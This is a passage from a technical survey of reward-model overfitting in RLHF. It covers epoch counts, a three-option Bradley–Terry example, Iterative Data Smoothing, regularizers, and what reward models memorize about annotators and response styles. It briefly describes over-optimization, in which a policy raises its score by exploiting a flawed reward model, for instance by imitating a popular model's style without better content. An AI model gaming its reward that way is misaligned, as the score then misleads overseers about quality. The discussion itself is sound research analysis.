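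In the team's reinforcement learning runs, several reward models trained for more than one epoch produced good policies. But reward models with very different scores did about equally well in those runs, so the harm from an extra epoch would have been hard to see.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The four projects differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| Project | Training data | Learning rate | Measure | More than one epoch |
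|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Validation loss | Clearly worse |
| Cohere | 4 million samples, then 350,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁵, then 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Not specified | Collapse on the second |
| Singhal and colleagues | 18,000 to 100,000 pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Held-out accuracy | No significant fall after five |
| Malik and colleagues | 80,000 to 350,000 pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Sometimes among the best |

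**Loss and accuracy.** Ouyang and colleagues reported that the loss got worse, while the two more favorable results measured accuracy. These measures diverge more when human labelers disagree. Suppose one held-out label in five goes against the majority, and a reward model always scores the majority's choice higher. If a second epoch doubles every score gap from 1.4 to 2.8, accuracy stays at 80% but the average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.62. With perfectly consistent labels, the same doubling would cut the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. A second epoch could therefore worsen the loss that OpenAI measured without reducing the accuracy measured in the other two results.

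This probably explains part of the disagreement, but none of the four projects published both accuracy and loss for successive epochs of the same run. It also cannot explain all of it. Ouyang and colleagues reported both measures only when comparing shuffled and grouped pairs, and there repetition had worsened accuracy as well as loss. Cohere described its second epoch as a collapse, which sounds like more than overconfidence.

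**Learning rate.** Singhal and colleagues used nearly the same learning rate as Ouyang and colleagues but saw a different outcome, so the rate alone does not explain the difference. Changing the rate by 50% hardly mattered in the standard InstructGPT recipe, but that recipe uses one epoch, and a rate that is safe for one epoch may not be safe for three. A lower rate could make repetition safer. Roughly speaking, three epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁶ move the network about as far per comparison as one epoch at 9 × 10⁻⁶, if batch sizes are equal. Some of the multi-epoch runs in RewardBench 2 may therefore have moved the network no further per comparison than InstructGPT's single epoch did. Malik and colleagues did vary epochs and learning rate together, and two-epoch runs performed competitively, but no one has trained for multiple epochs on InstructGPT's data at a lower rate to see whether the overfitting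 disappears.

The learning rate schedule may matter too. At the end of the first epoch, the learning rate is still high in a run planned for three epochs but has already decayed in a run planned for one. So evaluating a three-epoch run after its second epoch is not the same test as training a separate model for two epochs.

Smaller datasets did not consistently overfit sooner in these results, although a network can memorize 18,000 labels more easily than 4 million. Five epochs on the smallest dataset in the table did not cause a collapse, while the project with the most data reported the worst one. This comparison is loose because Cohere did not specify which of its data it had repeated. None of the four projects varied dataset size and epochs together in a way that would show whether larger datasets tolerate more passes.

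Repeated responses are the explanation with the most direct support, because the overfitting within one epoch went away when Ouyang and colleagues changed how the pairs were grouped. But they do not explain the damage from a second epoch. Once a prompt's pairs share a batch, two epochs update the model on each response only twice, compared with eight times in one shuffled pass over a ranking of nine. In a dataset where each response belongs to one pair, five epochs mean five updates per response. If the number of updates per response determined the damage, the models of Singhal and colleagues should have degraded more than InstructGPT's did in a second epoch.

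The projects' different results may come from their evaluation sets. OpenAI split its data by customer, so the validation prompts came from people who had contributed nothing to the training set, and memorizing training prompts gave a model no advantage. Singhal and colleagues tested on pairs held out from the same datasets, where similarities to the training pairs could hide some overfitting. Malik and colleagues used mostly unreleased prompts, so such similarities cannot explain their results. However, their benchmark has checkable answers, and a reward model may still detect wrong facts and broken instructions as well as before while it learns the quirks of individual labelers. Scoring the same series of checkpoints on both kinds of test would settle the question, but none of these projects did so.

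Singhal and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original network fixed and trains small additions to it. At the rank of 16 they used, the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix depends on about 131,000 trainable values instead of 16.8 million. This limit should make it harder for the network to memorize individual comparisons, which would fit with the near-zero gaps on their training pairs. This is also conjecture, but it would be quick to check, since one epoch on the WebGPT data took them about an hour on two graphics processors.

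### Why demonstrations tolerate repetition

Ouyang and colleagues did not follow the one-epoch rule in InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning in which they trained the policy to imitate demonstrations written by labelers. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch there too, but they trained for 16 because the policy's responses kept improving in both reward model scores and human ratings.

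In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) repeated data many more times. They trained language models on long worked solutions and held the number of updates at 51,200, so that more epochs meant fewer distinct examples. Olmo3-7B, an open model, averaged 17.2% on three sets of hard mathematics and science questions after one epoch on 51,200 examples, and 38.4% after 128 epochs on 400 examples. Validation loss rose substantially with repetition, and by 32 epochs the model correctly predicted every word fragment in a sample of its training solutions.

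Reward models are unlikely to benefit in the same way. Validation loss on a demonstration measures how well the policy predicts one writer's exact wording, and a policy can get worse at that while getting better at solving problems. Part of the gain also came from finishing more answers before running out of space. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that repetition mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

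A reward model cannot tolerate memorization in the same way, because the label is what it is supposed to learn, and if it memorizes a wrong label, it has learned a wrong preference. Even for demonstrations, repetition helped only up to a point. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same experiments, peaked at 29.1% after eight epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128.

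## Why fitting the data completely can fail, in a three-option example

InstructGPT's reward model overfit when OpenAI trained it for more than one epoch. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) explain such overfitting in *Iterative Data Smoothing* using an example without a neural network. They give each of a few fixed responses to a single prompt its own freely adjustable score, and show that the scores with the lowest training loss can be absurd.

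### A thousand comparisons and one

Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, and options 1 and 3 once. If the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, option 1 wins each comparison with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

The thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2 are enough to estimate the gap between their scores. Option 1 wins about 731 of them, and the loss on them is lowest when its score exceeds option 2's by log(731/269), which is 1.00, the correct gap. The single comparison between options 1 and 3 can't show a 73% win rate. If option 1 wins it, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. Option 3 appears in no other comparison, so no other data limits its score. If option 3 wins, which has a probability of 0.27, its score rises without limit instead.

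The predicted probabilities are wrong in both cases. A model that assigns probability 1 to option 1 beating option 3 is wrong 27% of the time, and its loss is unlimited each time. When option 3 wins, the ranking is also wrong, and a policy trained on the scores will choose an option with a true reward of 0.

Even when the gap is finite, one wrong label in 1,001 is enough to produce the rise and fall in true reward seen in over-optimization. Suppose training stops at scores of 1, 0 and 1.2 for options 1, 2 and 3. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β picks each option with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). If the starting policy chooses evenly, its average true reward is 0.33. At β = 1 this rises to 0.39, because the policy picks option 2 less often. At β = 0.2 it falls to 0.27, and at β = 0.05 it is 0.02, because the policy now almost always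 picks option 3.

### When maximum likelihood works

The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of scores that minimizes the training loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, this estimate's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds the lowest possible loss by more than any chosen amount. In their construction, each comparison involves option 3 with probability 1/n. The chance that exactly one comparison involves option 3 is at least 0.36, and if exactly one does, option 3 wins it with probability at least 0.26.

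The figure of 0.09 is conservative because the loss is also unbounded when option 1 wins the lone comparison, or when option 3 appears two or three times with the same result each time. With all such cases included, the probability of an unbounded loss is about 0.51. The probability that option 3 ends up infinitely far ahead of option 1 is about 0.11.

If the data follow the Bradley–Terry model, maximum likelihood recovers the true rewards as the number of comparisons grows without limit, a classical result for which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* cites a long line of proofs. The failure in this example is compatible with that result, which assumes that each pair's share of the comparisons is fixed. If option 3 appears in one comparison per thousand, a million comparisons will include about a thousand with option 3, and its score will settle near the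 truth. In the construction of Zhu and colleagues, option 3's share shrinks as the dataset grows, so the expected number of comparisons with it stays at one.

Preference datasets mostly grow in the second way, by adding new prompts and responses. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a single comparison per prompt as typical. The classical result therefore gives little assurance to a developer with a million comparisons, each on a different pair.

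The words "any amount" should be read with caution, because the theorem describes the limit of infinitely long training. Under plain gradient descent, the gap on a lone comparison grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so increasing it by 10 takes about 22,000 times as many steps. With n = 1,000, the pair makes up only a thousandth of new comparisons, so raising the average loss by 1 would require a gap of almost 1,400. The wrong ranking is the more practical danger, since it begins as soon as option 3's score passes option 1's.

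### The first gradient step

Zhu and colleagues also work out what happens if training stops after a single step. Suppose all scores start out equal and one gradient step uses the whole dataset. Then for any two options a and b,

r(a) − r(b) = α · [(wins(a) − losses(a)) − (wins(b) − losses(b))],

where α is proportional to the learning rate. With equal scores the model gives every comparison even odds, so each comparison pushes its winner up and its loser down by the same amount. In the example, the wins minus losses come to roughly the following.

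| Option | True reward | Option 1 wins the lone comparison | Option 3 wins the lone comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +463 | +461 |
| 2 | 0 | −462 | −462 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

One training step finds the best option even when the lone label is wrong, but it also scores option 2 far below option 3, although the two are equally good. The scores reflect the amount of evidence about each option rather than its quality, so another thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2 would double their scores even though neither option would be any better or worse.

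This tends to leave options that judges have seldom compared in the middle, below those with many net wins and above those with many net losses, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a penalty on such options. It protects against a lucky win, but it can also rank a good option too low. If option 3 had a true reward of 3 and judges had compared it with option 2 ten times, it would have about 9 net wins, far fewer than option 1's 462.

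They offer the theorem as a reason why one or two epochs work well in practice. The analogy is loose, because InstructGPT's single epoch took about 500 steps, and the model no longer gave even odds after the first step. But the analogy does hold in that one epoch uses each comparison to update the scores only once.

### Iterative Data Smoothing

A single step leaves even the well-measured scores far from their true values. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose Iterative Data Smoothing, which continues training but gradually changes the labels. Each label starts as 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Every epoch then has three parts:

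1. Update the reward model on the current labels, treating each as a target probability.
2. Compute the updated model's own probability for each comparison.
3. Replace each label with (1 − γ) × the old label + γ × the model's probability.

With γ = 0.7, a wrong label of 1 falls to 0.58 after one epoch if the model predicts 0.4 for that comparison. If the prediction stays the same, the label falls to 0.45 after the next epoch and now favors the other option. If the model had predicted 0.6, the label would have been 0.72 after the first epoch. The loss for a label of 0.72 is lowest at a score gap of 0.94.

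The theory behind the method relies on scores and labels changing at different speeds. Scores move quickly for pairs with many comparisons and slowly for pairs with few, while all labels move at the rate set by γ. With a suitable γ, the scores of options 1 and 2 reach the correct gap before their labels change much. The label on the lone comparison moves to one half before option 3's score changes much, so option 3 ends up between the other two.

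The method still has to be stopped early. Zhu and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the labels and rewards stop changing only when all rewards are equal and every label is one half, so running the method long enough would erase what the model had learned. They also tried a variant that keeps the labels but gives less weight to comparisons on which the model is unsure. The true rewards are one point at which this variant would stop changing the model, but it did worse in preliminary experiments and still overfit.

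Their first full experiment simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, with the same kind of imbalance as in the example. They compared Iterative Data Smoothing with maximum likelihood and with a "pessimistic" version of maximum likelihood, which subtracts more from an option's score the less often the option appears. Test loss kept falling for Iterative Data Smoothing but eventually rose for the other two methods. Policies trained on Iterative Data Smoothing's scores reached the best option, while the other two methods led to over-optimization. They ran only one random seed, and with so few comparisons, another seed could give quite different results.

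The second experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, relabeled by a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers sampled each label according to its Bradley–Terry probability, so the labels were noisy, unlike those in the simulation of Gao and colleagues. They trained proxies of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss under Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling until it leveled off.

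They then took the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss from each method and trained a 125-million-parameter policy against it. The gold score began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models but continued to rise with the smoothed ones. Choosing the lowest-loss checkpoint is a form of early stopping, so too many epochs can't explain the ordinary models' worse policies. On a second dataset, OpenAI's summary comparisons, the two methods differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the policies' gold scores again differed significantly.

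The results are encouraging, but the setup doesn't match the theory very well. At γ = 0.7, the value used in all the language-model runs, only 2.7% of the original label remains after three updates. The labels therefore change quickly, and a dataset with mostly one label per pair has no heavily compared pairs to learn first. The benefit may instead come from self-distillation, in which a network learns from soft labels produced by a network like itself. Zhu and colleagues mention this as a further advantage of the method. They also found it helpful to restore the checkpoint with the best validation loss at the end of each epoch. This largely prevents a run from getting much worse, so the smooth loss curves partly reflect a form of early stopping.

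### From separate scores to a shared network

In the example, a thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2 reveal nothing about option 3. A reward model, by contrast, computes all its scores with the same network. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as many Bradley–Terry models, one for each prompt, combined in a single set of parameters. If option 3 resembles option 2, learning that option 2 usually loses lowers both scores, which counteracts a wrong label in option 3's favor. Without this sharing, reward models could not work with one label per pair, because every winner's score would grow toward infinity and no new response could get a meaningful score.

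Sharing weights across examples makes the problem less severe but doesn't remove it. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which all examples share one set of weights, as in the last layer of a reward model. When the model has enough features to fit every label, its weights grow without limit and its expected loss on new data becomes infinite, even if no part of the data is rare. If training stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities instead approach the true ones as the amount of data grows.

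Fitting every label can also reduce accuracy. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, loss and error rate on new data both rose once the model began to fit every label. Wu and colleagues also prove that for a broad class of problems, any model that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. Their proofs assume that the features are normally distributed and that the stopping time is chosen using the true weights. A developer wouldn't know those weights and would have to use a validation set to decide when to stop.

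Uneven coverage therefore looks like one of several causes of overfitting. In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues say "the root cause" of both overfitting and over-optimization is the way the standard loss treats rare comparisons. The abstract of the conference version of *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) mentions only "potential reasons", which fits the evidence better. If most pairs in a real dataset have one label each, some subjects or styles of response could still be rare, but the experiments did not check whether the reward models overfit mainly on those.

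Hong and colleagues propose a different cause. A reward is the product of the length of the last layer's weight vector, the length of the response's hidden state (the network's internal summary of it), and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They found that the weight vector's length stays at about 1 throughout training, while the differences between hidden states grow larger and more uneven. They therefore add a penalty on the squared average reward in each batch. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty raised accuracy on complex comparisons by more than 5%. Policies trained with these models wrote responses 40% shorter and won 7% more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark.

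The two explanations are compatible, since a network may widen the score gaps on comparisons it has memorized by growing its hidden states. But the penalty would not prevent the failure in the three-option example. Scores of +100 and −100 average to zero and so incur no penalty, which means any benefit must depend on what the network shares between responses.

Later papers cite Iterative Data Smoothing, but none seems to have tested it independently. *PerSPL* (2026) uses a related procedure for unlabeled pairs. It trains a reward model on the labeled comparisons, uses that model to label some of the unlabeled pairs, and then trains a newly initialized model on both sets. It never changes the human labels, so its results would not show whether softening them prevents overfitting.

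### Weight decay, label smoothing and limits on the reward

Early stopping is one of several ways to keep scores from growing without limit. Another is weight decay, or an L2 penalty, which penalizes large weights. In the three-option example, it can do better than a single gradient step. When the lone label is wrong, adding the sum of the squared scores to the total loss gives scores of about 0.37, −0.63 and 0.26. Option 1 comes first, and the gap between options 1 and 2 is still close to 1. With a quarter of that penalty, the scores are 0.14, −0.86 and 0.72, and option 3 comes first. The strength of the penalty therefore needs tuning, just as the stopping time does.

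Wu and colleagues show that the two methods follow similar paths. When the penalty and stopping time are matched, the resulting weights differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. But Wu and colleagues also construct a dataset of two examples on which the distance between the solutions grows without bound.

Published comparisons of weight decay for reward models are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from language-model pretraining. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best run used eight epochs with the default decay of 0.1 and 16 with a tuned decay of 1.6. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that a decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting in ordinary language models, and that results improved steadily up to 0.5. Reward models would probably need even larger values because their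 learning rates are low. In the common form of weight decay, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. At InstructGPT's peak learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, a decay of 0.1 would shrink them by less than 0.05% over 500 steps.

Label smoothing trains on a target such as 0.9 instead of 1. In the example, option 3 still wrongly ends up above option 1, but by 2.2 points instead of infinitely far, and the correct gap between options 1 and 2 shrinks from 1 to 0.78. Results with real reward models are mixed. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared several restraints on a 2-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source and on two other preference tests, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

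| Training method | 400,000 pairs: held-out / HHH / MT-Bench | 40,000 pairs: held-out / HHH / MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 72.1 / 73.4 / 71.2 | 68.8 / 70.3 / 69.1 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 / 72.1 / 71.2 | 68.5 / 68.8 / 71.9 |
| Three-model ensemble | 72.8 / 76.8 / 73.7 | 69.9 / 72.2 / 71.1 |
| Added text-generation loss | 73.2 / 79.8 / 73.4 | 71.5 / 78.7 / 73.0 |

Label smoothing lowered four of the six scores and raised one. The most successful single-model method kept the original layer for predicting words and continued to train it on the preferred responses, so that the network would keep its language ability. Trained on 40,000 pairs, this model scored higher than the standard model trained on 400,000 on both outside tests, but not on held-out pairs. These scores don't show whether any of the restraints would make a second or third epoch safe.

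*GRAM* (2025) trains a reward model that outputs its verdict as text. Standard label smoothing raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% in one evaluation and from 82.1% to 82.5% in another, and a modified version reached 70.6% and 83.6%. Cohere also used soft targets in *Command A* (2025) but still reported a collapse on a second epoch, though its target for the most trusted pairs was 0.999, barely softer than 1.

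The Bayesian reward model of Hong and colleagues also makes the best score gap finite, by starting from the assumption that every preference probability is equally likely. With full weight on that assumption, the ideal prediction after one observed win is 2/3, a score gap of 0.69. With a tenth of the weight, the prediction is 11/12 and the gap is 2.4. Hong and colleagues say this guarantees prevention of over-optimization. That claim is too strong, because even a small gap in the wrong direction makes a policy favor the wrong option if the KL penalty is weak enough.

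Training on ties, for which the best gap is zero, also holds gaps down. In *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, adding tied pairs left accuracy about the same but improved results after policy training. Standard training had exaggerated the differences among the best videos. As with the summaries of Zhu and colleagues, validation accuracy alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer one reward model to the other.

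## What reward models memorize about datasets and annotators

In the three-option example, the scores overfit to a response that judges had rarely compared. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured how much reward models memorized each pair in two real, public datasets. The best predictors of memorization were the strength of a user's preference and incidental details of how the data was collected, such as which language model wrote a response or when a user joined the project.

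### Memorization of a single pair

The first dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people. At the start of a conversation, each person saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models and scored each one from 1 to 100. The model with the highest-scoring response then wrote both responses in every later turn. The English part of the second dataset, COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote all four responses to each prompt, and people only picked their favorite. In both datasets, the people who judged the responses also wrote nearly all the prompts.

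Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each dataset, every one on a different random subset. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. The pair's counterfactual memorization is

M = (average probability that the 20 models give to the preferred response) − (average probability that the other 5 give to it).

Suppose someone asks how to quiet a squeaky hinge and prefers "Put a drop of oil on the pin" to a six-paragraph guide. The 20 models trained on this pair give the short answer an average probability of 0.85. The five models not trained on it give 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.55, an average of 0.35. The pair's memorization is the difference between the two averages, 0.50.

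A pair can have low memorization because it is easy or because the models get it wrong even after training on it. Averages of 0.95 and 0.92 give a memorization of 0.03, and so do averages of 0.33 and 0.30. The researchers therefore studied both averages as well as the difference. Most pairs were easy, with both averages near 1, and strongly memorized pairs were rare.

They included or excluded all of a user's pairs together, so no model could use some of a person's judgments to predict that person's others. As a result, the measure combines memorizing a pair with learning about the person who judged it. Whenever a PRISM pair is in the training data, so are about 40 other pairs from the same user, and in COMMUNITY the number is close to 180.

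All the models trained for three epochs, although validation loss and accuracy were best after one. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. The overtraining was deliberate because it makes memorization easier to study, but a reward model trained for the usual single epoch has probably memorized less.

These runs support the one-epoch rule. They also weaken the idea that LoRA adapters (small trainable additions to a model) protected Singhal and colleagues' models from overfitting. Verhoeven and colleagues also used adapters, with 22.5 million trainable parameters, and the training loss still dropped sharply after each epoch, a sign of memorization.

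### Tracing memorization to features

To find out what memorized pairs have in common, the researchers described each pair by the differences between its two responses. They used automated tools and language models to measure 84 features of every response, including length, emotional tone, and whether it refused the request. From the datasets' records, they added the response model, user traits such as age and education, and the user's margin. In PRISM, the margin is the gap between the two scores the user gave. They then trained a small neural network to predict the two averages and the memorization of each pair from these features.

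On pairs outside its training data, the network predicted memorization with an R² of 0.39 in PRISM and 0.33 in COMMUNITY. It did better at predicting the average for models trained on the pair (0.56 and 0.63) and the average for the other models (0.52 and 0.38). Memorization is harder to predict because it is the difference between these averages, so a feature that affects both equally cancels out, while the noise in both remains.

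Shapley values, a method from game theory, then divided each prediction among the features. The contributions for a pair add up to the gap between its prediction and the average prediction. If the average predicted memorization is 0.10 and the hinge pair's is 0.45, length might contribute 0.25, the response models 0.12, and all other features combined −0.02.

The table gives the average size of these contributions. The numbers are useful only for comparing groups of features. Each cell lists the value for pairs in the training data, then for pairs outside it, then for memorization.

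| Feature group | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Response model | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.45 | only one model |
| User's margin | 0.35 / 0.11 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.38 / 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 / 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behavior | 0.12 / 0.25 / 0.13 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.04 |
| User traits | 0.06 / 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.50 / 0.19 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 / 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.01 |

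Which feature matters most depends partly on how importance is measured. In PRISM, the response model has the largest average contribution to memorization, but when used as the only input it explains 2% of the variation, compared with 21% for the margin. The response model seems to matter mainly in combination with other features.

### Pairs with a large margin

For pairs in their training data, reward models gave the preferred response a higher probability when the user's margin was larger. For other pairs in PRISM, the margin made hardly any difference except at the extremes. Memorization was therefore highest where users had the clearest preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because an ideal reward model would get obvious pairs right from general rules and save memorization for difficult ones. They suggest that widening the score gap on easy pairs is a safe way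 to lower the training loss.

That explanation seems incomplete. The standard loss pushes hardest on the pairs a model gets wrong, because the push is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the preferred response. This factor is 0.7 when the probability is 0.3 and 0.1 when it is 0.9.

The loss used for PRISM may account for part of the result. Following Meta's recipe for Llama 2, the researchers added a margin term, which is meant to require a wider score gap where the user's preference was stronger, by up to one point in their version. The loss therefore pushes the model toward a high probability on training pairs with large margins.

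The COMMUNITY models were trained without this term, and the margin mattered even more for them. But COMMUNITY does not record how strongly people preferred a response, so the researchers estimated the margin from prompts that several users had judged. If eight users choose response A and two choose B, the training data contains the same pair with opposite labels, and no reward model can fit them all. The loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.8, which leaves only 0.2 for the two labels favoring B, even though the model trained on them. The estimated margin would therefore predict how well any reward model fits its training pairs, regardless of which pairs it memorizes.

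The ideal is also debatable. Some low-margin pairs differ in subtle ways that a good judge would notice, but others are near-ties or involve political questions on which users disagree. Memorizing one user's answer to such a question does not help predict another user's.

### Response models and recruitment waves

Each of the 21 language models in PRISM has its own style, and reward models learned to recognize these styles. The reward models' ranking of the 21 models closely matched the users' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. When a user preferred the response from a generally less popular model, reward models that had not trained on that pair often predicted the wrong preference. Reward models that had trained on it did much better because they had memorized the exception.

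Style has some value as a cue because it can help identify which language model wrote an answer, and better models tend to write better answers. But it doesn't measure the quality of the individual answer, and it fails when the comparison includes a new model with an unfamiliar style. A policy trained against a reward model that relies on style could raise its score by imitating a popular model's style without improving the content.

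In COMMUNITY, where all responses came from one model, user traits were the second most important group after the margin. Most of their effect came from people with a secondary education or less. Reward models predicted these people's preferences much worse when their pairs were not in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English proficiency or the topics they discussed, but found that roughly nine in ten had joined in a second recruitment wave, added to reach less educated people. They conclude that the reward models had memorized a user trait that reflects how the data was collected.

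Education and recruitment wave are nearly impossible to separate here because only about 2% of all users, or some 15 people, had little education and came from the first wave.

The reward models also probably did not learn anything about the wave as a whole. Each model trained on about four-fifths of the users, which would normally include most of the second wave, so a pattern common to the wave should have helped the model predict the remaining members' choices. Its predictions for them were poor. More likely, these users' choices were noisier or differed more from person to person, so the model could fit them only by memorizing them.

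### Length, compliance and their exceptions

Length and complexity affected reward models' predictions more than twice as much for pairs outside the PRISM training data as for pairs in it. The models had learned that longer, more complex answers are usually preferred, and they applied this rule to new pairs even where it was wrong. To fit training pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred, they had to memorize them.

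Compliance followed the same pattern. Reward models easily predicted preferences in new pairs when the user preferred a response that did what they asked, but had to memorize preferences for refusals. In PRISM, they also had to memorize preferences for responses with a disclaimer or a comment about being an AI, and for the roughly 1% of responses that were not in English.

The models did not seem to favor sycophancy in the same way. One of the three sycophancy features marks responses that accept the user's framing of a question without challenge. In both datasets, reward models did worse on new pairs when only the preferred response did this, and they relied more on memorization to fit such pairs.

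A second analysis derived features from the responses themselves instead of starting from a list. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that summarizes the difference between two responses as a few active features, and had GPT-5 describe each feature. In PRISM, long, neutral, fully compliant answers were typical of the pairs that reward models got right with or without training on them. Brief answers, some a single word, were typical of the most memorized pairs, and political controversies were typical of those in between. The COMMUNITY features were harder to tell apart, probably because one model wrote all the responses.

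Memorizing exceptions to a faulty rule lowers a reward model's training loss without correcting the rule. Suppose a model favors length too much and has memorized a thousand pairs in which the shorter answer won. It will still overrate new long answers from the policy.

### Model size, adapters and noise

The estimates are noisy because only five models were trained without each pair. In the hinge example, the average of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.09. The noise matters less for averages over thousands of pairs, but it makes the value for any single pair unreliable.

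Adapters are another reason for caution, because earlier research cited by Verhoeven and colleagues mostly found that networks trained with them memorize less than fully trained networks of equal performance. A fully trained reward model might therefore memorize more. Larger models might also memorize more. The researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, using eight training runs that included each pair and two that left it out. Memorization was slightly higher, its values correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same groups of features predicted it. They draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

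The results are also correlational. Memorized pairs tend to have short preferred answers, for example, but nobody has lengthened those answers to see whether the memorization disappears.

### Annotators outside the training data

Age, education and the other recorded traits only modestly predicted memorization in PRISM, but reward models could still memorize personal quirks. Raj (2026) found in *PEBS* that some PRISM users spread their ratings across more of the 100-point scale than others, and some start from a higher baseline. Adjusting a reward model's scores to each user's habits cut the error in predicting their ratings by 8.6%. Of six recorded traits, only gender had a statistically reliable link to these habits, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in users' baselines.

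Traits are therefore a poor stand-in for individuals. But a user who stretches or shifts the scale still ranks the same response first, so these habits have little effect on the labels reward models usually train on. Verhoeven and colleagues also report that memorization varied far more among a single user's pairs than between users, which suggests that personal quirks are not the main cause of memorization.

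A more direct test is to train on some annotators' preferences and predict those of others. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time with three random seeds, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the labelers left out and 72.4% on the labelers in the training groups.

The gap of 2.8 points is small, but the labelers were similar. OpenAI had selected about 40 contractors with a screening test, trained them on the project, written detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Other labelers, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening, preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's about as often as the original team did, though this tests the policy more than the reward model.

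*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on PRISM users, who are far more varied. It trained on half of 1,286 users and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. An ordinary reward model trained on their pooled pairs reached 64.0% accuracy on new pairs from those users and 61.0% on pairs from the other users. But the public reward model it started from had already scored 58.8% and 57.3% on the two groups, so training on PRISM accounts for only about half of the 3-point gap between them.

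Another test used judgments from 40 of the workers who had compared OpenAI's summaries. Training on 100 pairs from each of 20 workers gave 60.0% accuracy both on those workers and on the other 20. With 150 pairs each, accuracy was 63.2% on the training workers and 64.3% on the others. An ordinary reward model therefore seems to learn little about individual annotators, perhaps because it has no direct way of telling them apart.

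Reward models that give each user separate parameters can overfit strongly to the users in their training data. One such method, PAL, reached 70.8% accuracy on PRISM users in its training data but only 59.0% on others. LoRe, proposed by Bose and colleagues, also fits parameters to each user but avoided this gap. It learns a few shared reward functions and fits only their mixture to each user. It reached 71.0% on both groups, after fitting each new user's mixture on about four of their preference pairs.

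Much larger losses appear when annotators write the examples themselves. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three language-understanding datasets in which workers had written the questions or sentences. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 workers, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points on questions from groups of workers absent from the training data. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped in about half of the tests.

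For the most productive writers in two of the datasets, moving 10% to 30% of a writer's examples into the training data raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points, so the questions were not simply harder. The model could also often identify these writers from their text alone. Annotators who judge responses give a model less to recognize them by, since they contribute a choice and at most a prompt. This would explain why reward models lose only a few points on new annotators.

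### Test sets with the same annotators and response models

When developers hold back a random share of their comparisons for testing, the same annotators and response models appear in both the training and test sets. Anything a reward model has learned about those annotators and models raises its test score, even if it would be useless on other data.

Suppose users prefer model A's answers to model B's 65% of the time. A reward model that recognizes A's style and always favors it will score 65% on a random test set of held-out pairs from A and B, without judging the content. The same rule does no better than chance on pairs from two unfamiliar models. Accuracy on the random test set can't distinguish this reward model from one that reaches 65% by judging the content.

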